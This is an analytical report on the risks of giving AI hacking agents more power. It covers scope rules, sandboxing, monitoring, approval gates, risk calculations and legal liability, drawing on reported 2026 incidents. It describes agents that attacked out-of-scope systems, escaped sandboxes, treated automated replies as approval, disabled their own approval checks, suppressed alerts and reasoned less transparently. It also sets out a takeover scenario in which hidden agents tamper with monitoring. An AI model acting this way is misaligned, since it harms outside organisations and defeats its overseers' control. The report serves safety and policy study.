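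About 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. The Next Web reports that the US government later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a vetted group of defenders. By October the public could use a successor, Fable 5.1. Meanwhile, an organisation that relied on one of these models for repairs had learned that it could lose the model for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

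OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that same month to 20 government-approved partners. The Next Web doesn't say whether any law required this. An executive order also covers sharing new models with the government before release, but such an order directs federal agencies and can't by itself create a new duty for a private company. If no act of Congress backs a request to share a model early, a developer that agrees does so voluntarily, even if refusing would be unwise.

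| Arrangement | What makes it binding |
|---|---|
| The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law |
| Sharing models before release | For agencies, the executive order; for developers, only a statute or their own agreement |
| Joint review for Specialized Access | Anthropic's programme rules, as far as applicants are concerned |
| Identity checks, user limits, data retention | The developer's terms, which members accept as a contract |
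| Staying out of systems without permission | Criminal law in most countries, whatever tier the user has |

It is hard to tell whether the joint review is voluntary. Anthropic presents it as collaboration, but a company that has just had two models suspended may not feel free to decline.

Most of the everyday safeguards therefore depend on contracts that the developers wrote and can change. In October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from firms that wanted to build its least restricted models into products for their own customers. By early December it was accepting such applications for defensive products whose customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output.

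## Limits on what the system may do

Even if the clinics hire a tester who passes every background check, the tester's agent might attack the wrong server. Preventing that requires limits on the agent itself. After their incidents in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI announced many of the same limits. These include instructions, which work only if the model follows them, and technical barriers, which should hold even if it doesn't.

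### A written scope

A written scope mainly prevents misreading, and it takes little effort to write. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had made clear which systems were in scope.

AISI measured the effect of clearer limits on internet use in simulations modelled on recent incidents. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. AI models simulated every outside system, so no real systems were at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to OpenAI's system card. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

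A scope has to cover permitted actions as well as targets. According to OpenAI's (2026) notice about outside testing, the instructions for AISI's July exercise listed the permitted networks and named several forbidden systems. The instructions did not cover what the agents could do with their internet connection. Any list of forbidden systems will leave something out, so it is safer to forbid everything that isn't on the permitted list.

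To write that list, the clinics have to know what their booking system connects to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already advises organisations to keep track of their connected systems and who owns them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The advice is meant to help organisations survive attacks, but it also applies to running agents.

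A narrow scope also leaves some flaws undiscovered. If the printing firm's server is off the list, the agent won't discover that the server accepts letters from anyone. And a scope can't restrain a model that understands it but ignores it. AISI examined a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, and found that Astra had considered the scope in all of them but often went ahead anyway.

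### No internet access without a reason

An agent can't attack a server it can't reach, so cutting off its access to outside servers helps prevent unauthorised attacks, whether the agent has misjudged which servers it may attack or is deliberately exceeding its permissions.

AISI used to leave the internet on in its simulated networks, but now requires someone to justify the connection each time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI's latest tests, published on 1 December, ran with the internet off.

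Those tests also show why the rule is useful. AISI told the models to take over Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network it had built. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The error happened even after a summer of incidents caused partly by faulty set-ups. This time the models could not reach a real organisation, and the error mainly damaged the test results.

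An agent that searches source code loses little by working offline. OpenAI's agents found their Linux flaws on isolated virtual machines, and an owner can load the necessary tools beforehand. Working offline is harder when the software depends on outside services, because somebody has to build imitations of them. An agent at grade 4 needs some connection, but the owner can limit that connection to the addresses in the scope.

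The barrier also has to hold when the agent tries to get past it. OpenAI's agents got past their sandbox in July. In later controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual machines, Help Net Security reports, and OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. Such testing is a good use of the models, but it finds only the weaknesses that today's models can find. A clinic without OpenAI's staff could instead run the agent on a spare computer with no network connection and no patient data.

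### Tasks the agent can finish or abandon

Agents stuck on impossible exercises caused much of the trouble in July. AISI is adding checks that each of its tasks has a solution within the rules. This works for an exercise because its author knows the answer. A defender who asks whether a suspected flaw can be exploited doesn't, so the defender has to make it easy for the agent to give up. The agent needs a quit command that works and a clear statement that "I could not exploit this" is an acceptable result.

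Newer models seem better at accepting failure. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting, and it never attacked the decoys in the other 98.7%. It did less well in simulated office work. When it met a barrier such as a refused login, it looked for another way to do the job in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these cases were low-stakes, but the same habit caused trouble in July.

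The owner can also set a time limit, but the system would then miss some difficult discoveries. Astra completed Zero Energy in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours. A 40-hour limit would have stopped at least six of those runs before they succeeded. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a median of 15.4 hours, so an owner would need to reconsider the limit with each new model.

### Monitoring that can stop a run

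In July AISI noticed its agents' behaviour through general security monitoring, after they had been active for three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It has since announced monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as an agent attempts it.

According to its system card, OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools and alerts staff who can stop it. A similar system for customers examines the agent's reasoning, actions and their context for signs that it is working outside the user's instructions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

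Monitoring is the most broadly useful of these limits because it can catch a misread instruction, a deliberate overstep or a malicious user. OpenAI acknowledges that it uses a significant amount of computing power, and people also have to check what it flags. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags, which a small team could easily check. It raised minor flags on 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400. A team that also checked the minor flags to catch trouble early would soon have more than it could read. Security work is even harder to monitor because so much of the permitted activity looks like an attack.

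An alert is also useless if the damage happens before anyone reads it. The attacker's agents in the PaperCut campaign entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. A monitor for an agent that fast should pause the run before alerting a person. A false alarm in a sandbox would delay the work by a few minutes. On a live server, a pause halfway through a repair could leave the booking system down, so the owner also needs a quick way to restore the old version.

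OpenAI is worried about how long its monitoring will keep working. Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. If the trend continues, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Monitors should still be able to spot the most destructive acts from the agent's commands alone, but they would not be able to spot a flaw that the agent quietly left out of a report.

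### Approval before acts that nobody can undo

Some of the worst actions agents took in 2026 involved publishing malicious code, sending messages to strangers or deleting someone's account. A person can prevent such actions by reviewing them first, if the agent has to wait for the person's decision.

Telling a system to ask before acting isn't enough. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous requests, with and without a policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. The table gives the share of tests with a bad outcome.

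| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Astra, any bad outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Astra, unauthorised transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal but Astra only a little, since Astra had fewer failures to begin with. These tests include deliberate traps, so failure rates in ordinary work should be lower. Still, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one test in 23 even when given the policy.

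AISI's simulations had a similar result. Astra often asked for permission before an attack, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is an improvement, but a person has to be there to answer, and the system has to treat silence or an automatic reply as a refusal.

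The agent also shouldn't control the approval settings. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra set up a helper that ran every hour and turned off approval for the helper's individual actions without asking the user.

Reviewing requests for approval takes time. OpenAI's agents produced 2,308 suspected Linux flaws in 12 hours, and someone who spent two minutes on each would need about 77 hours. After a few hundred harmless requests, most people would start clicking "yes" out of habit. A careless approval may be worse than none, because others will assume that someone checked the request.

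The clinics should therefore require approval only for the few acts that matter. An agent working in a sandbox doesn't need permission for each test. It could block a suspicious account overnight without waking anyone, since staff can unblock it in the morning. It should not be able to delete patients' letters, email strangers or publish code without a person's approval.

Patches are harder to handle because there are many of them and each could do damage. The NCSC now urges organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and careful review takes up some of that time. An owner can test patches automatically and install them in stages, but someone still has to decide whether each change is right.

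### Stopping the agent and telling people

Even with all these limits, the owner needs a plan for when something goes wrong. The organisations involved in the summer's incidents responded at very different speeds. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert and cut off internal access to its most capable models. But OpenAI says AISI didn't tell it about the incident until 3 August, six days later.

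Anthropic began notifying the victims four days after it found the first signs of trouble. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI.

A plan for the clinics could fit on one page. It would name the people who may stop the agent at any hour, explain how to cancel the agent's passwords, and list a contact at the printing firm and every other connected company. It should also cover the clean-up. AISI had to work with GitHub, a site where many programmers share code, to remove what its agents had left there. The NCSC says organisations should be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while keeping critical services going, so a clinic would need some way to book appointments in the meantime.

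Stopping everything disrupts a lot of work. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations, including those with no known fault. An owner who expects to lose a week's work by stopping may hesitate, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let the ExploitGym run continue. It helps to agree in advance on which events end a run automatically.

### Which changes are in place

Monitoring of agents doesn't protect anyone until it is running, so the table separates the changes the organisations have reportedly made from those they had only announced in the accounts they published after the incidents.

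| Organisation | Reported to be in place | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of all Astra's work with tools; alignment tests that a new model must pass before internal use; training without internet access | A review of how outside testers handle scope, internet access, stopping and notification |
| Anthropic | Extra monitoring of evaluations, which found the faulty connection | Wider continuous monitoring; better tools for investigating incidents; stricter checks on outside testers |
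| AISI | No internet access in the Zero Energy tests; detailed network controls in evaluations other than its simulated networks | The same controls in its simulated networks; real-time monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |
| Irregular | Safeguards added to the faulty test environment | A paper on running cyber evaluations safely |

Most of the middle column relies on what the organisations report about themselves. The entry on OpenAI's training comes from a Russian article in The Insider, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. It reports that OpenAI resumed training in October after its second pause in three months, with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet. AISI's 1 October update describes the changes it had made "and the work that remains", so it has probably kept some of its promises since August.

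OpenAI also disabled and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it. These measures apply only to that model, so the monitoring and network limits matter more for future models.

### What OpenAI's 0.07% measures

OpenAI's best evidence that its newest cyber model stays within limits is a single comparison with the model's predecessor. According to IBTimes Australia, the older GPT-5.6-Cyber strayed outside its limits in 5.51% of the runs that OpenAI graded, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%. Both models ran without the safety instructions that OpenAI recommends for real use. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no failures.

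According to the Astra system card, the runs came from the honeypot version of ExploitGym, in which the decoy is a service that holds a second flag. Getting this flag takes real hacking. The model fails the test if it attacks the service, no matter how many legitimate attempts it has already made without success. The test used two such services. It doesn't measure whether a model will email a stranger, publish harmful code or mistake a real company for a fictional one.

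If the same rates held over 100,000 runs, GPT-6 Cyber would go out of bounds 70 times, almost 99% less than its predecessor's 5,510. Even so, 70 attacks on unassigned systems would be a serious problem for a large developer. If a sandbox independently stopped 99 of every 100, fewer than one would get out on average. But the two safeguards aren't fully independent, because an agent that goes out of bounds is also the most likely to look for weaknesses in its sandbox.

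The figure of 70 is uncertain too. A test needs at least 1,334 runs to produce a rate that rounds to 0.07%, and with exactly that many runs, that rate would mean a single failure. The true rate could then plausibly be as high as 0.4%, or 400 in 100,000, though a larger test would narrow the range.

The test may also not have been entirely new to the model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had not built training exercises for Astra to match the honeypot test. But GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation made to resemble the July incident, according to CyberScoop's account in The Vanguard USA. If so, its low rate partly shows that OpenAI can train away a known failure. This is useful, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

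### Why AISI's rates are so much higher

AISI's simulations are much less reassuring about Astra, the model on which OpenAI based GPT-6 Cyber. The last column of this table applies each rate to 100,000 runs to show the scale of the differences. It doesn't forecast what would happen in ordinary work.

| Test | Model | Out-of-scope rate | Per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 5,510 |
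| OpenAI's honeypots | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 70 |
| OpenAI's honeypots | Astra | 0% | 0 |
| AISI, internet not mentioned (in OpenAI's card) | Astra | 12.0% | about 12,000 |
| AISI, internet ruled out (in OpenAI's card) | Astra | 0.4% | 400 |
| AISI's results of 28 September | Astra | 29.2% | 29,200 |

Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means breaking into people's systems by tampering with software they install, in 29.2% of runs. This is more than double the 12% that OpenAI published on 3 September. Luck can't explain the difference, because with 499 runs it would usually move the rate by no more than about three percentage points. AISI probably used a different set of simulations or counted runs differently in its later results. Without a confirmed explanation, it is best to treat the two figures as separate results rather than average them.

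The difference between AISI's 12% and 0.4% is easier to explain because AISI had changed the scope. Much of the gap between AISI's results and OpenAI's 0% probably comes from the situations they tested. OpenAI planted a decoy next to the task, while AISI simulated an open internet full of other people's software and, in most runs, did not clearly instruct Astra to stay off it.

The two tests rank the models differently. Sol attacked OpenAI's decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra attacked them in none. In AISI's September results, Sol completed a supply-chain attack in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Sol's lower rate may be partly because it is less capable, since completing such an attack takes skill as well as willingness. But an owner who had seen only the decoy results would have expected Astra to be safer on both tests.

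The danger may be smaller than AISI's figures suggest. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that it is in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. AISI is still investigating this. The same doubt applies to good results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use.

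Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement gave the favourable comparison, 0% for Astra and 48% for Sol, but left out AISI's findings. OpenAI included those findings in the system card, but a customer who read only the announcement would have missed the most worrying evidence about the model. The announcement's 48% also differs from the card's 55.4%, perhaps because the card's figure is for the highest reasoning setting.

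### Outside investigation

Developers have an interest in believing that they have fixed the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, executives at other AI companies were pressing it for details. OpenAI promised a public technical report, which it later published, and a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

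METR wants companies to keep a record of incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions, and to routinely let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

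Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, such as a stage of training that rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's remedy addresses it. For this, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In a deeper investigation, they would remove parts of the training data to see what changes.

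Wijk and colleagues described what OpenAI's agents did but not how the behaviour arose, and the public still knows much less about its cause. OpenAI's explanation is that training on impossible tasks had rewarded cheating. This may well be right, but if it is wrong or incomplete, OpenAI could train a model to pass the honeypot test without removing the underlying habit. Investigators with access to the training data could help settle the question in a way that another good score on the same test could not.

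METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have released a newer model, so it suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. METR also depends on developers for access, and they will be reluctant to show outsiders their training data. But a quick internal account isn't enough, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its own July explanation in September.

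Testers need the same scrutiny as developers. AISI intends to work with METR on an independent review of its July incident, but they were still deciding what the review would cover when AISI published its incident report.

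## Weighing the gain against the harm

The clinics can usually give an agent some power over their systems without giving it full power. If they decide against live testing, the agent can still attack a private, sandboxed copy of the booking system and show which flaws are real. The case for or against live testing should therefore leave out both the flaws found this way and the risk that the agent escapes the sandbox, because the clinics would find those flaws and run that risk anyway.

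It makes more sense to compare each grade of delegation with the one below it. Moving up a grade is justified only if the added benefit exceeds the added expected harm. Expected harm is the damage from each possible accident multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible accidents.

The rule can mislead an owner who starts from the wrong grade. Suppose a company is $8 million worse off letting agents build exploits in a sandbox than it would be if they only read code (grade 1). Moving to live testing would satisfy the rule if it made the company $5 million better off, but the company would still be $3 million worse off than at grade 1. An owner should compare a new grade with every lower one, and with not using the agent at all.

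### From the sandbox to live systems

A large hospital group has agents that build exploits in a sandbox. Its own engineers write the patches, so it skips grade 3 and considers grade 4, which means testing live systems with permission. Live testing should find more, because the sandbox copy doesn't include forgotten servers or passwords shared between departments. Suppose the extra findings prevent $20 million of damage. The figures here are illustrative, except for an out-of-scope rate of 0.07%, which comes from OpenAI's honeypot test of GPT-6 Cyber.

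In 10,000 runs, 7 leave their scope. Six do no lasting damage, and one causes a breach that costs somebody $5 million. The group is still $15 million ahead. But live testing also adds some chance, p, of a catastrophe that costs $10 billion, such as an agent disabling hospitals across the country. The move pays only if

$20 million − $5 million − (p × $10 billion) > 0

so p must be below 0.15%. This is the added chance for all 10,000 runs together, and it comes to about 1 in 6.7 million per run.

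Nobody has measured p. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that the risk is this low, the group would need about 20 million runs without a catastrophe, or 2,000 repeats of the whole programme. Honeypot tests can't establish p either, because they don't measure damage.

The limit on p also moves a great deal when the other assumptions change.

| Change to the assumptions | Highest acceptable p |
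|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| The added benefit is $10 million | 0.05% |
| A catastrophe costs $100 billion | 0.015% |
| 0.4% of runs leave their scope | None, because the move loses money even without a catastrophe |

In the last row, 40 runs leave their scope. If one in seven of those still causes a $5 million breach, the breaches cost about $29 million. GPT-6 Cyber's true rate of leaving scope could plausibly be that high. The $20 million figure is no more certain, because nobody has shown that AI-assisted repairs have reduced break-ins.

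A narrower version of this step may be better. The group could let the agents reach only its own addresses and require a person to approve any test that might interrupt care. If this kept $16 million of the benefit and prevented the $5 million breach, the group would gain $1 million more than with the broader version, and p would probably be lower too.

### A skill that also defeats containment

The worked case assumes that the barriers around an agent stay equally strong as the agent improves. The most serious objection to giving an agent more power is that there is good reason to doubt this. The agent is valuable because it finds flaws that nobody knew about, and sandboxes, monitors and network filters are software that has such flaws too. Its owner can therefore rely on these barriers less as the agent becomes more useful.

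Better behaviour can make up for weaker barriers, but only up to a point. The chance that an agent escapes during a run is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that the barrier fails when it does. If an older model tries in 5% of runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it escapes 5 times in 10,000 runs. If its successor tries 50 times less often, in 0.1% of runs, but succeeds in half its attempts, it escapes just as often. The successor's greater skill could also let it do more harm once it was out.

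OpenAI strengthened its security after the attack on Hugging Face, yet on 20 September another of its agents escaped from a sandbox during training. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives the account in California's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before staff stepped in. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own findings that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California chose these examples to win a case, but the findings are awkward for OpenAI because they come from its own reports.

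The barriers can also weaken without anyone changing them. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, imagine a company that builds a testing agent with safeguards that work well. Later a customer switches to a stronger model, or the model's provider upgrades it, and the new model gets past them. A clinic that had checked its sandbox would have to check it again after every upgrade.

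Some barriers, such as keeping the agent on a computer with no network connection, work just as well when the agent gets better at attacking software. The owner can also use the agent to find and repair flaws in the sandbox, which should work best if the sandbox is a small program that rarely changes. So the objection is weak for an agent that reads code or builds exploits offline. It is much stronger at grades 4 and 5, where the agent needs a connection to do its job.

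### Ajeya Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks it was a warning of something far worse. The cheating known six months earlier involved single agents editing tests or opening answer files. Writing for herself and not for METR, Cotra said the attack felt like more than half the way from that cheating to a full AI takeover, which would begin with the AI company itself.

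Cotra thinks that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She then describes a plausible path to disaster, in which the hidden agents tamper with the monitoring and then draw newer, more capable models into the group. The company keeps handing more of its work to these systems until they control how it develops AI. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems, and the agents could seize power by force. Cotra also worries that there may be no second warning this clear, because later agents could hide their activity better and companies could cover up the problem.

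A sceptic can reply that the agents were trying to pass an exercise and showed little sign of seeking lasting power. They had administrator access to much of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the only customer content the company found they had opened was five datasets apparently linked to the exercises, according to IBTimes UK. Cotra concedes that the agents weren't trying hard to be stealthy or to plan for the long term.

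The reply is right about most of the agents' aims, but an agent can collect power without seeking it for its own sake. Two-thirds of the agents in the investigators' sample targeted shared systems or login details in general, presumably because these are useful for almost any task. An agent aiming only for a high score would also benefit from a hidden foothold that survives until the next exercise. Still, nobody has reported an AI system going from a few days of cheating to months of concealment, which would be a big step.

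This warning is hard to turn into a value for p. Cotra's path has roughly five steps. If each had a 30% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole path would have a 0.24% chance, which is above the limit in the worked case. At 25% each, the chance would be 0.1%, below the limit. Nobody can judge such steps accurately enough to tell 25% from 30%. A takeover would also cost far more than $10 billion.

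But most of this risk comes from the companies that train the models and run thousands of agents near their own research systems. A hospital group that starts testing its live servers with an agent adds very little. Cotra's warning is therefore a much stronger argument against letting agents act freely inside OpenAI or Anthropic than against letting one test a hospital's website.

### People who never agreed

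In the worked example, the hospital group gains $20 million and a stranger loses $5 million. The net gain is $15 million, but the stranger receives none of the benefit and nobody asked for their permission.

Security testers have traditionally dealt with this by attacking only systems whose owners have consented. Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents make this harder because they remove three restraints at once. Nobody can fully predict what the agent will do, its actions can affect systems outside the test, and people with little training can use it. Older tools usually loosened only one restraint, and the other two could make up for it. Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made exploits, let more people carry out attacks, but the operator still chose the target.

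The paper came out before the fuller investigations, and it wrongly says that Anthropic's models broke out of their sandboxes with new zero-days, when the connection was open. The argument still holds despite this mistake. It also suggests a remedy the paper doesn't spell out, which is for the owner to restore restraints one at a time. Even if nobody can predict the agent's next step, a sandbox limits what it can affect, and requiring a trained operator limits who can use it.

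Requiring a person's approval doesn't protect strangers by itself. As Happe and colleagues point out, it helps a careful operator avoid accidents, but a malicious operator can approve the attack.

Requiring consent from everyone an agent might harm would be too strict. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission to use the road, but the public sets speed limits, tests drivers and makes them carry insurance, so pedestrians have some protection and a claim to payment if they are hurt. AI agents have few comparable rules so far, and money can't repair every harm, such as a patient's loss of privacy when a stranger reads their psychiatric letters.

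An owner who counts only its own losses will also take too much risk. Suppose a security firm worth $50 million faces the same choice as the hospital group. A catastrophe can cost the firm no more than it is worth, so it expects to profit from the move as long as p is below 30%. The limit for society as a whole is still 0.15%.

### Losses that nobody can undo

In expected value, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion is equal to a certain loss of $10 million. In the worked case, one hospital group with p at 0.1% gains $5 million on average. If 1,000 organisations made the same choice and their risks were independent, they would together gain $15 billion against an expected $10 billion in losses from catastrophes. The move still looks worthwhile, but there is a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

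Whether savings elsewhere make the risk of a catastrophe acceptable depends on what the catastrophe would destroy. An industry can use those savings to rebuild servers, but they can't bring back patients who die because hospitals lose their systems.

The case for precaution is that when a loss may be irreversible and nobody knows its probability, an owner shouldn't treat that probability as zero. Waiting also keeps the choice open. The hospital group can start live testing next year, when it may have better evidence, but it can't undo a breach. On this view, anyone who wants to move up a grade should have to show that the worst outcome is limited, even if objectors can't prove that it will happen.

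Refusing also exposes people to risks they never agreed to. If a flaw lets strangers read a patient's letters, the patient did not consent to a slower search for that flaw. Criminals who lock a hospital's computers can also cause irreversible harm. A rule against every choice that might cause irreversible loss would therefore forbid both testing and not testing.

A model's refusal to help can hurt the victim of an attack. During the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyse the intruders' actions with commercial frontier models, but the developers' filters blocked the requests, according to *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. The defenders faced full safeguards even though the attacking model had most of its safeguards off. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead.

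That reply is convincing against a ban on using AI for defence. It is weaker against refusing a single grade, because an owner who rejects live testing can still search the code, build exploits in a sandbox and hire human testers. The owner then gives up only what all those methods would miss. The hospital group also has different duties to different people at risk. It owes its patients protection and owes strangers at least not to attack them, and protecting its patients well doesn't release it from its duty to strangers.

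Happe and colleagues favour proportionate limits on access until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist. They think attackers will gain more in the short term, though the same tools may eventually help organisations that can't afford human testers. They don't estimate the size of either effect.

Expected value works well enough for harm that the owner can repair and pay for. For rare, very large losses, it makes more sense to set a separate limit that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh. For example, an owner could rule out live tests on any system whose failure might kill someone, however many flaws the tests would find. The owner wouldn't need to estimate p, but would need to know which systems those are.

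### Why laws about intent fit badly

If the clinics' agent breaks into the printing firm's server, the firm can't sue the agent because it isn't a legal person. The firm has to hold someone else responsible, perhaps the clinics, a testing company they hired or the model's developer.

Happe and colleagues compare the user to an employer, who remains responsible for the foreseeable actions of employees. They also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's broader view that everyone whose actions contributed to the harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. His view may be good ethics, but a criminal court has to decide what a particular person did and intended.

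The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information. A human who did what the OpenAI agents did to Hugging Face would almost certainly have committed this offence. But the OpenAI staff who started the evaluation intended the agents to stay in a sandbox, and the agents, which did intend to get in, can't be defendants.

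Above the Law, a legal news site, objects that the CFAA requires intent, not malice, and that the models clearly intended to get into Hugging Face's systems. The point about malice is fair, but a prosecutor would still have to explain why a model's intent counts as the company's.

In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest a possible way round the problem. Another part of the CFAA covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, sets the model to exploit software and leaves it some route to outside networks. That plausibly describes what OpenAI did. But in the wording they quote, recklessness applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still face the difficulty of proving that the access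 was intentional.

Their best precedent is the case of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, even though the program spread and did its damage without further orders from him. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Bruce Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI and how its case differs from Morris's. He calls both cases experiments that escaped the lab. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to disable them, whereas OpenAI didn't intend its agents to leave the sandbox.

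American courts had not yet decided how to judge intent in such a case when lawyers commented on it in August. The closest ruling came on 4 August in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the federal appeals court lifted a temporary order against Perplexity. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the judges also urged caution about extending an anti-hacking law to new technologies.

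If other courts follow this reasoning, the clinics would face more legal risk than the developer when the clinics' own agent enters the printing firm's server. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI system itself contacts the other company's server. The ruling probably does little to protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI both made the agents and set them to work.

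British law has a similar gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should also be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause serious harm online.

A victim seeking compensation has less to prove than a prosecutor. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, but not that it meant to break in. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) predicts that most civil cases will take this form, and notes that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. OpenAI could perhaps have argued in early July that nothing like this had happened before, but a company that leaves a sandbox connected to the internet in December can't make that argument.

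Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record can help show that a company wasn't reckless. But it can also prove that the company knew about the danger, so it protects only companies that acted on the risks they recorded.

### What governments have done since July

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not change the definition of the crime.

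On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which means harm to a considerable number of people. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI intended a break-in. The state also says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models.

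The nuisance claim involves much the same weighing as the worked case. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that the potential harm to outsiders exceeds the social value of unsafe testing. Testing dangerous models is valuable, but the claim is about unsafe testing, and the fair comparison is with the same tests in a better sandbox, which would have given OpenAI most of the same knowledge.

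OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 of these when Bonta sued. Not all of them were successful attacks. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 violations, the fine would be $200,000 for each defendant, about a sixth of what OpenAI spent on one search of Linux. A court could count far more violations, but an order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

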